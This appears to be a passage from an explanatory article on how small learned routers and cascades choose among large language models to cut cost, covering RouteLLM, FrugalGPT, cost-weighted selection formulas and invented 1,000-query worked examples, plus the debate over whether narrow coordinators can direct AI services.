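# Small Learned Routers and Model Cascades: Can the Coordination of AI Systems Stay Narrow?

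## What does it mean for a small model to coordinate larger ones?

Model routing means keeping several large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) available and letting a separate, usually far smaller program decide which of them answers each request. The main reason to do this is price. In 2024 Anthropic charged $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from Claude 3 Haiku and $75 from Claude 3 Opus. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) cites this difference as a reason to send simple questions to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for the rest.

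A router built at Microsoft uses a small text classifier, DistilBERT, to choose among eight LLMs. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy 150 shares of a company at the current market price. The LLM that handles the request has to call one software function to look up the price and another to place the order, and if it enters "Sell" instead of "Buy", it does the opposite of what the user wanted. Before any LLM sees the request, DistilBERT reads the conversation and the list of available functions, then estimates the probability that each LLM would get the function calls right. DistilBERT has 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while LLMs typically have billions. The router drops the models whose probabilities fall below a threshold and sends the request to the cheapest one left. If all eight look likely to fail, it calls none of them and returns the request.

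DistilBERT writes no text, so it could not have placed the order itself. It chooses an LLM within 16.7 milliseconds in 99% of cases. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on test queries DistilBERT had not seen, its choices produced correct calls 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the best of the eight LLMs used alone, and at 59% lower cost.

Many people have used a router without knowing it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was several models, some weaker and cheaper than others, with a router choosing among them for every job (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users and Go subscribers, who preferred the standard chat,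 but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers.

### Routers, cascades and orchestrators

A coordinator's model pool is the set of models it can choose from. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a router over a fixed pool of K models as a function r that maps each query q to a number from 1 to K, identifying one model in the pool. This is a very limited notion of coordination because the router chooses once, using only the query and no model's answer, and adds nothing to what the chosen model writes.

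A cascade has more information than a router because it tests an answer before deciding whether to try another model. It sends the query to a cheap model, applies a test to the answer (the escalation rule), and passes the query to the next, stronger model if the answer fails. This adds time and expense, since the user waits for the failed attempts and somebody pays for them. Agarwal and colleagues rejected cascades for their agent because the decision had to come within milliseconds. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a router can pick any model in a broad pool but cannot revise the choice once an answer exists, whereas a conventional cascade can reconsider the answer but cannot freely choose the next model. Its own design combines the two methods by allowing the system to stop or try any unused model at each step. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for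 Efficient LLM Inference*, restrict their survey of both methods to independently trained LLMs. That limit also excludes the "routers" inside a mixture-of-experts model, which send tokens to different parts of one network.

Routers and cascades are both coordinators, meaning components that decide which model does what. An orchestrator is a coordinator that works over several steps and may divide the task, write instructions and combine results. The one in *E³-Orch* (2026) first proposes an intermediate objective. It breaks this objective into subtasks, notes which depend on which, and gives each to a model whose listed abilities, cost and tools fit the work. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then integrates the results and either starts another round or gives a final answer.

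Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, recommends routing when inputs fall into distinct categories that a classifier can recognise accurately. It recommends an orchestrator when nobody can predict the subtasks beforehand, as with a change to a large program, where the number of files to edit depends on the change itself. The guide also describes a loop in which one model writes and another evaluates and gives feedback, so judging can be a separate role.

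From these designs one can extract five jobs that a coordinator may have.

| Job | What the coordinator must produce | Router | Cascade | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a model | One name from the pool | Yes | Yes, usually in a fixed order | Yes |
| Judging an answer | Accept or reject | No | Yes | Often |
| Dividing the task | A set of subtasks and their order | No | No | Often |
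| Writing the instructions | A text for each subtask | No | No | Often |
| Combining or revising results | A finished answer | No | No | Often |

The second column, which lists what the coordinator must produce, matters more than the order of the rows. Selecting and judging require a choice from a short list, while the other three jobs require the coordinator to compose something. Selection can also depend on decomposition. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) observes that a general-purpose orchestrator must learn when and how to decompose a task before it can make any routing decision. A router avoids this problem because the task has already been divided. In the share-trading example, the user supplied a request of manageable size, and the LLM that received it worked out that it had to look up the price before placing the order.

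There is some evidence that skill at one part of coordination does not guarantee skill at another. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests LLMs as orchestrators and has another LLM score them separately on decomposition, delegation and aggregation. Aggregation, which means combining partial results into a coherent answer, consistently scored lowest, and weaker models did especially badly at it. An LLM's scores are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern is a reason not to treat "coordination" as a single ability that a system either has or lacks.

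### Three senses of "narrow"

"Small" and "narrow" are loose words. A coordinator can be narrow in size, with few parameters; in its actions, able only to pick one of K models; or in knowledge, knowing little about the subjects the models work on. People often infer one kind of narrowness from another, usually limited knowledge from small size, but this inference is unreliable.

A router's size does not determine how many actions it can take. Ong and colleagues built four routers to choose between one strong and one weak model. One of them was Llama 3 8B, an LLM with 8 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as DistilBERT. Its training had exposed it to a great deal of human knowledge, but as a router it could take only two actions. The Microsoft router is smaller but can choose any of eight LLMs or decline, which gives it nine possible outcomes, or a little over three bits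 of information per query.

Choosing from a short list of models also limits what can go wrong. At worst, a router sends a query to the wrong model, which may still answer well. But an orchestrator can leave a necessary subtask out of its plan, and then no worker will be assigned it, however strong the workers are.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to pin down, as the nearest-neighbour router shows. The developer collects past queries and records how well each model in the pool answered them. A text encoder turns each query into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new query arrives, the router computes its embedding, finds the k recorded queries with the closest embeddings, averages each model's scores on them, and picks the model with the best average, perhaps after a deduction for cost. The best nearest-neighbour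 router in the experiments of *RouterBench* (2024), a standard test set for routers, used 40 neighbours and a ready-made encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

The nearest-neighbour rule has no trained parameters of its own, and a person could apply it with a table and a calculator. It still works about as well as any other method. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router matched and often beat far more elaborate learned ones. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods and ranked it in the top two on all five of their benchmarks, though the leading methods differed by only a fraction of a percentage point, so the exact rank means little.

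A router that compares embeddings works only if nearness between them predicts which models will do well. The embeddings come from an encoder pretrained on a broad range of text, so a router with a narrow rule and few actions can still depend on a component with broad knowledge of language. Counting only the parameters that change when a developer trains the coordinator hides this dependence.

The router also depends, less visibly, on someone grading past answers. Agarwal and colleagues ran 77,891 training queries through all eight LLMs and compared every function call with a known correct one. This grading gave the system its knowledge of what a right answer looks like before the router handled its first live request. The router may keep only a rather crude version of that knowledge, short of understanding the subject. Lu and colleagues argue that current routers mostly learn which models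 are stronger overall, and little about which will succeed on a particular query.

### The dispute

The intuition that a coordinator needs broad competence comes from working life, where anyone who directs specialists must know enough about their fields to decide whom to ask, what to ask for and whether the result is good. Theories of the firm include a similar idea, called "absorptive capacity". Richard Ngo makes the argument about AI in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Eric Drexler's proposal that many bounded AI services could do the work expected of one general agent. Ngo argues that even if capable modules already exist, combining them for new tasks "will require a broad understanding of the world".

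Ngo argues that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. On this view, an overseer that allocates work on a large scale would also need to plan and to monitor its plans over long periods. Ngo anticipates the answer that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and says the disagreement would then be about whether such a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

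Experiments with orchestrators give this side some support. *AOrchestra* (2026) keeps Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the worker model and changes the coordinator. The system scored 80.00% when Gemini 3 Flash also coordinated, but only 56.97% when the coordinator was Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model. That was still better than the 49.09% Gemini 3 Flash scored by itself in a standard loop of reasoning and tool use, so a coordinator weaker than its workers helped somewhat.

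The opposing side can point to routers that already save money. Ong and colleagues cut costs by more than half on some benchmarks without a substantial loss of quality. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, their best router was a small scoring formula of the kind used in film recommendation. It did much better than their router built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, although the Llama router did best on grade-school mathematics. The MT Bench result weakens their apparent concession to Ngo that routing "requires a deep understanding of the query's complexity" and of the models' capabilities. Others have tried to extend selection to multi-step work. In TRINITY, for example, a small selector leaves the planning to stronger models.

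The evidence for routers depends on the baseline they are compared with. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings against a coin toss between two well-chosen models, weighted to make the costs equal. None of the routers did better than the coin toss. In such cases, the saving comes from the choice of the two models, which a person can make once, and routing each query individually adds no measurable benefit. A coin toss cannot explain every result, because its accuracy always lies between those of the two models it mixes, and the Microsoft router scored higher than any model in its pool. However, its lead was less than three percentage points, on tests drawn from the same sources as its training data.

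Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different jobs in mind. The successful routers select which model to use, while something else divides the work, writes the instructions and produces the final answer. Ngo's claim is about combining modules for tasks that nobody has yet divided, so these routers are not counterexamples to it. But his argument doesn't show that one broadly competent component must do all the remaining jobs. A narrow coordinator might hand the planning to a stronger model, or learn to divide tasks within a limited domain.

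People who propose building AI as separate services hope that no single component will need general competence, because narrower components would be easier to understand and contain. Whether such a system can do without a generally competent agent depends on whether a narrow component can direct the services.

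## How does a router choose a model before seeing any answer?

Most routers split the choice into two steps, which Lu and colleagues assign to a predictor and a selector. The predictor reads the query and gives each model in the pool a score that approximates its probability of answering correctly. The selector turns these scores into a choice. If price did not matter, it would take the model with the highest score. But price is usually the reason for having a router, so the selector also subtracts something for cost and picks the model with the highest value of

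U = (1 − λ) · p − λ · c

Here p is the predicted probability that the model will answer this query correctly, c is the cost of calling it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. The router picks the model with the highest p when λ = 0 and the cheapest model when λ = 1. Between those values, λ sets how much predicted accuracy the router will give up to save money.

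Suppose a strong model costs 20 times as much as a weak one, so c is 1 for the strong model and 0.05 for the weak one. For one query, the predictor estimates that the strong model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and the weak model 60%. With λ = 0.2, the strong model scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 and the weak model scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.47, so the query goes to the strong model. If the operator raises λ to 0.3, the scores become 0.33 and 0.405, and the same query goes to the weak model because the extra 30 percentage points of predicted accuracy no longer justify the higher price.

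Because λ is used only in the second step, an operator can change the budget without retraining the predictor. *LLMRank* (2025) uses three settings to get performance-first, balanced and cost-first routers from one design. The balanced version came within 1.8% of the quality of GPT-4, the most accurate single model in the comparison, at about a twelfth of the cost.

The formula is still standard in 2026, although the notation varies. *R2-Router* (2026) uses the version above. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) replaces λ with a weight α on quality, equivalent to 1 − λ. *LLM Router* (2026) reverses λ, so that λ = 1 means "ignore cost". Anyone comparing settings across papers has to check whether a higher value favors quality or lower cost.

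The router must also predict cost, because providers charge by the token and an answer's length is unknown until the model has written it. *LLM Router* assumes that each model's answer will be as long as that model's median answer on the training queries. *R2-Router* chooses how much to spend along with which model to use. Its predictor estimates how good each model's answer would be at several levels of cost, and its selector then searches for the combination of model and cost with the best score.

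At λ = 0 the predictor only has to rank the models correctly. At any other setting the size of its estimates matters too, because the selector weighs a difference in probability against a difference in price. A predictor that ranks the models correctly but exaggerates the gap between them will send too many queries to the expensive one.

### Two models and a threshold

With only two models, the formula reduces to a single comparison. The selector calls the strong model when

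p(strong) − p(weak) > λ / (1 − λ) × (c(strong) − c(weak))

If the two prices are fixed, the right-hand side is the same for every query and acts as a threshold. With the prices above and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2375, so the router calls the strong model only when it predicts that model is at least about 24 percentage points more likely to succeed than the weak one. Once λ passes roughly 0.51, the threshold exceeds 1 and the router never calls the strong model.

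The chance that both models answer correctly is included in both probabilities on the left-hand side, so the subtraction cancels it. This leaves the chance that only the strong model succeeds minus the chance that only the weak model does. The router therefore needs to estimate only whether the choice of model will make a difference, not whether the user will get a correct answer.

In *RouteLLM*, Ong and colleagues use a simpler version that predicts only the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. If this probability is at least α, a threshold the operator chooses, the strong model gets the query. A higher α sends more queries to the weak model and saves more money. The rule doesn't subtract the probability that the weak model would win, but this omission matters little when the strong model's answer is seldom worse.

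### A thousand queries

An invented workload of 1,000 queries shows what a router can gain from these predictions. Both models would answer the same 650 correctly. Only the strong model would get 250 right, only the weak model would get 50 right, and both would fail on the remaining 50. A call to the weak model costs 1 unit, and one to the strong model costs 20.

Sending every query to the strong model gives 900 right answers and uses 20,000 units. A fairly good router sends it 400 queries, including 200 of the 250 that only the strong model can answer and, mistakenly, 10 of the 50 that only the weak model can answer. With the 650 queries that both models can answer, the router gets 650 + 200 + 40 = 890 right and uses 400 × 20 + 600 × 1 = 8,600 units. An oracle router, which is imaginary and has every model's result before it chooses, calls the strong model only for the 250 queries that need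 it.

| Policy | Calls to the strong model | Right answers | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the weak model | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Always the strong model | 1,000 | 900 | 20,000 |
| Coin toss, 40% to the strong model | 400 | 780 (on average) | 8,600 |
| Router | 400 | 890 | 8,600 |
| Oracle router | 250 | 950 | 5,750 |

The router costs 57% less than sending every query to the strong model and loses 10 right answers, while random routing at the same cost loses 120. To match the router's 890 right answers, random routing would have to send 95% of the queries to the strong model, at a cost of about 19,000 units. The router's predictions are therefore very useful here, even though they are rather poor. It missed a fifth of the queries that needed the strong model, and 190 of its 400 calls to the strong model were for queries on which the weak model would have done just as well.

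Saving money is easy in this workload because the choice of model makes no difference for 700 of the 1,000 queries. A router that roughly estimates difficulty can send most of those to the weak model, saving 19 units on each. If it misjudges a few hard queries, the loss is small compared with the saving.

Scoring above 900 is much harder. Sending a query to the weak model instead of the strong one raises the score only if the query is one of the 50 that the strong model gets wrong and the weak model gets right. It lowers the score on the 250 queries that only the strong model gets right. The router avoided most of those 250, but the 600 queries it sent to the weak model still included 50 of them, along with 40 of the 50 that could raise the score. It therefore got 10 fewer queries right than the strong model would have alone. To beat the strong model, it would need to find the 50 useful queries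 with few of the 250 mixed in.

Measuring difficulty more accurately would not solve this. If a router could measure exactly how hard each query is, and the strong model were at least as reliable as the weak one at every level of difficulty, the router's prediction for the strong model would never fall below its prediction for the weak one. At λ = 0 it would therefore gain nothing by choosing the weak model, and its expected score would be 900. To do better, it would need information about what causes this particular strong model to fail. Even then the gain would be limited, because the oracle router gets only 50 more answers right than the strong model does.

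### RouteLLM

Ong and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for routing between a strong and a weak model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) calls their method the most prominent one built on preference data. The strong model was a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which cost an average of $24.70 per million tokens, and the weak model was Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, at $0.24. Because GPT-4 Turbo cost about a hundred times as much, the total cost depended almost entirely on how many queries went to it.

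A predictor needs examples of queries on which one model did better than another. Ong and colleagues took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. They started with 80,000 votes and kept about 65,000 after removing very short prompts. Votes can cover open-ended requests, which have no answer key, but they record what people like, and people may like an answer for its style as much as for its accuracy.

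The votes were also spread over 64 models, so an average pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of them. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their standing on the Arena leaderboard. They treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak", so that a vote between, say, Claude 1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo counted as evidence about strong and weak models in general. They discarded the models' answers and trained the routers only on the prompts and the record of which side won.

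They then built four predictors of the strong model's chance of winning.

Similarity-weighted ranking needs no training in advance. When a query arrives, the router compares its embedding with that of every past query and gives more weight to votes on similar ones. The weight is 10 raised to the power 1 + S, where S is the similarity, so a vote on a near-identical prompt (S = 1) counts ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one (S = 0). The router then computes a rating for each side from the weighted votes, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into ratings. The difference between the two ratings gives the probability of a win. Because the router repeats this calculation for each query, it handled only 2.9 requests a second.

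Matrix factorisation is borrowed from film recommendation, with models in place of films and queries in place of viewers. Each model has a vector, a short list of numbers learned in training. The router shrinks the query's embedding to the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products using learned weights. The sum is that model's score for the query. The router then subtracts the weak model's score from the strong model's and passes the difference through a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probability that the strong model wins. This router handled 155 requests a second.

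The third design is a BERT-type text classifier, like the DistilBERT in Microsoft's router. Ong and colleagues fine-tuned all of the classifier's parameters on the votes. The fourth is Llama 3 8B, which receives the query inside an instruction and outputs a probability for each possible verdict.

The routers that the RouteLLM project has released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face range from 205,000 parameters for the matrix factorisation router to 8 billion for the Llama router, which is about 39,000 times as large. The RouteLLM paper describes the classifier as BERT-base, but the released version, *bert_mmlu_augmented*, is XLM-RoBERTa, a related multilingual model with 278 million parameters. The matrix factorisation count excludes the OpenAI embedding model that this router and the similarity-weighted router both use to convert the query into a vector.

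#### Labels from a judge

Because 65,000 votes were too few for some of the designs, Ong and colleagues tried two ways of adding examples. For open-ended chat, they used GPT-4 as a judge. Nectar, a collection of prompts, already included GPT-4's answers to many of them, so they had Mixtral answer the same prompts and asked GPT-4 which answer was better. This produced about 120,000 labels for around $700.

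They needed no judge for multiple-choice questions. They ran both models on about 1,500 questions from the validation set of MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 school and university subjects, and checked the models' responses against the answer key.

The routers were compared by how much of the gap between the two models each one closed. In the 1,000-query example, the gap is 200 right answers and the router makes up 190 of them, or 95%. The table gives the percentage of queries each router had to send to GPT-4 to close half the gap, so lower is better.

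| Router | Parameters (released version) | MT Bench, votes only | MT Bench, with judge labels | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, with answer-key labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 49.0% | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | None trained | 37.9% | 23.2% | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 205,000 | 25.3% | 13.4% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| BERT-type classifier | 278 million | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.4% | 41.3% |
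| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 28.8% | 31.5% | 48.9% | 35.5% |

On MT Bench, the matrix factorisation router needed about half as many GPT-4 calls as random choice when it had only the votes, and about a quarter as many once it had the judge's labels. With those labels, the classifier went from much worse than random to second best. The Llama router got slightly worse at the halfway mark, though it improved over the full range of budgets. To close 80% of the gap, every router with judge labels needed fewer GPT-4 calls than the best router without them. The labels mattered more than the router's design, and adding parameters did not reliably help.

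MT Bench has only 160 questions, however, and the figure for random choice is uncertain by about four percentage points. The evaluation is also partly circular, because GPT-4 produced the extra labels by comparing its own answers with Mixtral's, and an LLM judge scores MT Bench too. Ong and colleagues took standard precautions against bias in GPT-4's judgements, but some of the improvement may come from the router learning what LLM judges prefer.

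The routers did less well on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions and an answer key. Trained on votes alone, no router did much better than chance, and the similarity-weighted one did worse than chance. Adding 1,500 answer-key labels brought three of the four routers down to about 35% of calls, even though those labels made up less than 2% of the training data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all four routers did worse than chance when trained on votes alone, and adding judge labels again made them better than chance.

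Ong and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely the training queries resembled the test questions. They measured each test question's similarity to its closest training query and averaged the results. The average was 0.61 for MT Bench but only 0.48 for MMLU, and adding the 1,500 extra questions raised the MMLU figure to 0.57. Their routers did better where the average similarity was higher. With three benchmarks this is only suggestive, but it makes sense because a router trained on few exam questions has little basis for predicting which ones Mixtral will fail. A developer whose users ask unusual questions would first have to collect and grade a sample of them.

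#### How large the savings were

In a blog post about the work, Ong and colleagues report that their routers kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by over 85% on MT Bench, 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K, compared with using GPT-4 for every query. These numbers are correct but easy to misread.

A router that reaches "95% of GPT-4's performance" on MT Bench has closed half of a small gap between Mixtral and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 9.3, and 95% of that is 8.8, which is halfway between the two models' scores. Mixtral alone must therefore have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score. Closing 80% of the gap requires sending 31% of calls to GPT-4, more than twice as many as closing half of it.

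The comparison with GPT-4 alone also includes savings that choosing models at random would have made. On MMLU, the best router reached 95% of GPT-4's score while sending it 54% of queries, which was 14% cheaper than random choice at the same quality. Random choice must then have sent GPT-4 about 63% of queries, saving about 37% of the bill without any predictions. Compared with random choice, the savings from routing are modest on MMLU but much larger on MT Bench, where routing was 3.66 times cheaper for the same quality.

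The paper's measure of success also assumes that a router's quality will lie between that of its two models. This isn't strictly true, since the oracle router in the 1,000-query example closes 125% of the gap. But the assumption suits the aim of *RouteLLM*, which was to lose as little quality as possible for a given saving. A router can do that just by estimating how difficult each query is.

Running the routers cost very little. Similarity-weighted ranking was the most expensive, at about $39 per million requests, and added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating the answers with GPT-4. The Llama router, despite its size, cost about $5 per million requests.

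#### Transfer to other models

Ong and colleagues then replaced both models without retraining the routers. They used two new pairs, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The training data contained no answers from any of these four models.

The routers worked about as well as before. To close 80% of the gap between the two Claude models on MT Bench, random choice had to send 72% of queries to Opus, while the matrix factorisation router had to send 36%. For the Llama pair, the figures were 76% for random choice and 29% for similarity-weighted ranking.

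The routers and test questions had not changed, so the predictions contained no information about Claude or Llama 3.1. They could only rank the MT Bench questions by how much a strong model was likely to help. The ranking still worked for the new models because the questions on which GPT-4 does better than Mixtral tend to be those on which Opus does better than Sonnet. Ong and colleagues conclude that their routers had learned common characteristics of queries that separate strong models from weak ones, which is close to the rough sense of difficulty in the 1,000-query example.

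The test was fairly easy. It used only MT Bench, the benchmark most similar to the training data, and in both new pairs one model was clearly stronger than the other. If one model had been good at law and the other at programming, ranking questions by difficulty would not have shown which to call. To use a specialized model like these, a router needs some information about the model itself.

All the models in the main experiment are now obsolete. Mistral's *Mixtral 8x7B* page lists March 2025 as the weak model's retirement date, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a 2026 shutdown for the GPT-4 preview. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives retirement dates for the Claude pair of July 2025 for Sonnet and January 2026 for Opus. The method does not depend on those models, but the percentages come from models with a particular gap in quality and a hundredfold gap in price, so a developer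 should not expect the same savings from a current pair.

### Other ways to make the prediction

Later routers mostly keep the selector and change the predictor. Lu and colleagues sort the designs into several families, which differ in the kind of grades they learn from and how they generalise from old queries to new ones.

The nearest-neighbour router is the simplest to maintain, because new grades only need to be added to its table of past queries. Li measured how long it takes to build the table's search index. On one processor core, indexing 15,117 queries took about four seconds, and by extrapolation indexing ten million would take 47 minutes.

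Clustering condenses this table. The developer divides the recorded queries into groups with similar embeddings and stores each model's success rate in each group. A new query joins the nearest group, and the router uses that group's success rates as its predictions. Nine models and 50 groups require only 450 stored rates, but the router makes the same predictions for every query in a group.

A correctness classifier learns to predict from the query how likely each model is to answer correctly. The Microsoft router based on DistilBERT is one example. The classifier can be very small, and the best one in *RouterBench* had two layers of 100 artificial neurons on top of a ready-made encoder. *LLM Router* runs the query through a full LLM, and a small network turns that LLM's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the query) into a correctness estimate for each candidate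 model. All these classifiers need training examples in which someone has graded the models' answers as right or wrong.

Pairwise ranking needs only comparisons, from which the router learns which of two models tends to give the better answer to a certain kind of query. With enough comparisons, it can rank a whole pool, including models that were never compared directly. The four *RouteLLM* predictors use this method with two classes of model. For open-ended requests, comparisons are easier to collect than grades, but if both models fail, a comparison can record only a tie or the less bad answer. Unlike the Microsoft router, a pairwise router therefore has no basis for declining a query that every model is likely to get wrong.

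The leading methods were almost tied in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, so a developer can reasonably choose a family of methods based on the available grades and the time allowed for each decision.

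## How does a cascade decide that an answer is not good enough?

A cascade chooses between models after it has an answer to examine. The weak model answers every query, and a scorer rates the answer, usually with a number between 0 and 1. The scorer can be a separate small model or a formula applied to the weak model's output. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the cascade discards it and sends the query to the strong model, whose answer goes to the user unchecked. Longer cascades repeat the test after every model except the last. Luis Garicano's economic model of the firm has a similar structure, in which workers pass the problems they cannot solve up the hierarchy.

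Raising the threshold sends more queries to stronger models, which costs more and usually produces more right answers. An operator can set the threshold by testing values on past queries, but there are more careful methods. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes one by Jung and colleagues that calibrates the threshold to guarantee a level of accuracy, and cites a reduction of up to 82.5% in calls to the strongest model.

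### The price of trying the weak model first

Let c1 be the cost of a call to the weak model and c2 the cost of a call to the strong one. Every query pays c1, and a fraction e of them, the escalation rate, pays c2 as well. The average cost per query is therefore

c1 + e · c2

Sending everything to the strong model costs c2 per query. The cascade is cheaper when c1 + e · c2 < c2, and dividing by c2 gives

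e < 1 − c1/c2

If the strong model costs 20 times as much as the weak one, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of queries. The limit drops to 50% if the strong model costs only twice as much. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that a weak model that often fails can use up the saving, because each escalation adds the cost of a complete run of the strong model to that of the failed attempt.

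Checking an answer also adds to the cost, and *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) includes a separate term for it. If each check costs d, the limit falls to 1 − (c1 + d)/c2. For a classifier with a few million parameters, d is close to zero. But if the cascade checks by asking the weak model the same question four more times, the first stage costs 5 units instead of 1, and the limit in the 20-to-1 case drops from 95% to 75%.

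In the invented workload of 1,000 queries, the weak model gets 700 right at 1 unit per call, and the strong model gets 900 right at 20 units per call. Suppose a check escalates 350 queries, including 225 of the 250 that only the strong model gets right and, mistakenly, 5 of the 50 that only the weak model gets right. The cascade then gets 920 right, made up of the 650 that both models get right, the 225 that needed the strong model and were escalated, and the 45 that needed the weak model and stayed with it. It uses 1,000 × 1 + 350 × 20 = 8,000 units. The router got 890 right and used 8,600 units.

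The cascade also does better than the strong model alone, which the router could not do. The router had to predict where the strong model would fail, whereas the cascade only has to detect when the weak model's answer is right and keep it. Here it keeps 45 right answers that the strong model would have replaced with wrong ones. It also keeps 25 wrong answers that the strong model would have corrected, so it gets 20 more questions right than the strong model.

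This gain comes from judging the weak model's answer rather than the question alone, just as a teacher can better tell whether a pupil got a sum right after seeing the pupil's work. It depends on how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones. The figures above fit a check that catches 90% of the weak model's wrong answers and rejects about 11% of its right ones. The table compares this check with a poorer one, which catches 70% and rejects 20%, and with a perfect one.

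| Policy | Calls to the strong model | Right answers | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the strong model | 1,000 | 900 | 20,000 |
| Router | 400 | 890 | 8,600 |
| Cascade, good check | 350 | 920 | 8,000 |
| Cascade, poorer check | 350 | 865 | 8,000 |
| Cascade, perfect check | 300 | 950 | 7,000 |

With the poorer check, the cascade uses the same number of units and does worse than the router. With the perfect check, it matches the oracle router's 950 right answers without any information about the strong model. It uses 1,250 more units than the oracle because it makes attempts with the weak model that it then discards, and escalates the 50 queries that neither model can answer.

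### FrugalGPT

Image recognition systems used cascades long before LLMs existed. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied them to commercial LLMs and reported that a cascade could match the best individual model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost. The 2024 journal version describes the cascade's design and the conditions under which it achieved this saving.

The scorer is DistilBERT, the small classifier that Agarwal and colleagues used for their function-call router. Unlike that router, the scorer takes both the query and an LLM's answer as input and estimates whether the answer is correct. For each LLM, Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy on answers labelled right or wrong.

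The system also learns which models to call and in what order, and it uses the same order for every query. An optimiser searches for the sequence of up to three models, and the thresholds between them, that give the highest accuracy within a budget. There are too many combinations to try, so the optimiser skips sequences in which the next model would rarely correct the previous one's mistakes.

On HEADLINES, a dataset of financial news, the models had to classify what a headline implied about a price as up, down, neutral or none. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser chose a cascade that queried GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, first, then J1-Large from AI21, then GPT-4. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37. About a third of the queries reached J1-Large and 16.6% reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less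 than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, partly because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on 6% of all the headlines.

The 98% saving comes from the same dataset, but with a smaller budget, at which the cascade only just matched GPT-4's accuracy. The savings were smaller on the other four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Best single model | Saving at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEADLINES | Choose one of four labels | GPT-4 | 98.3% |
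| AGNEWS | Choose one of four labels | GPT-4 | 75.4% |
| OVERRULING | Choose one of two labels | GPT-4 | 73.3% |
| COQA | Free-form answer | GPT-3 | 59.2% |
| SCIQ | Free-form answer | GPT-3 | 52.3% |

These savings depend on March 2023 prices, when GPT-4 cost 150 times as much as GPT-J per input token. They also depend on labelled data. Chen and colleagues used half of each dataset to train the scorers and choose the sequence, then tested on the other half, so the scorer had been trained on many graded answers to the same kind of question. When they changed the proportions of the four labels in HEADLINES, the cascade still performed well, but the queries were all financial headlines.

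Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with newer models and again cut costs by more than 90% on HEADLINES and SCIQ. Output from GPT-4 Turbo still cost 200 times as much as output from the cheapest Gemini model. But GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o on one task at a small fraction of the price. In such cases, a developer can save a good deal by switching models, without a cascade.

A simpler cascade without a trained scorer gives a rough idea of how much the scorer adds. It accepted GPT-J's answer when GPT-J had assigned a high average probability to the words it wrote, and otherwise called GPT-4. This matched GPT-4 on HEADLINES at 60% lower cost, while FrugalGPT saved more than 90%. Some of that difference may come from the third model FrugalGPT could use. The scorer's size also mattered, since one with 11 million parameters did worse than DistilBERT (67 million) or BERT (110 million).

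### When the weak model's confidence misleads

A low score means that the weak model's answer is probably wrong. The cascade also needs some reason to think that the strong model will do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible escalation rule. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the weak and strong models are right about a query, and let c be the cost of escalating, measured as the amount of accuracy the operator would give up to avoid it. Keeping the weak answer has an expected loss of 1 − p1. Escalating has an expected loss of 1 − p2 + c. The cascade should therefore escalate when

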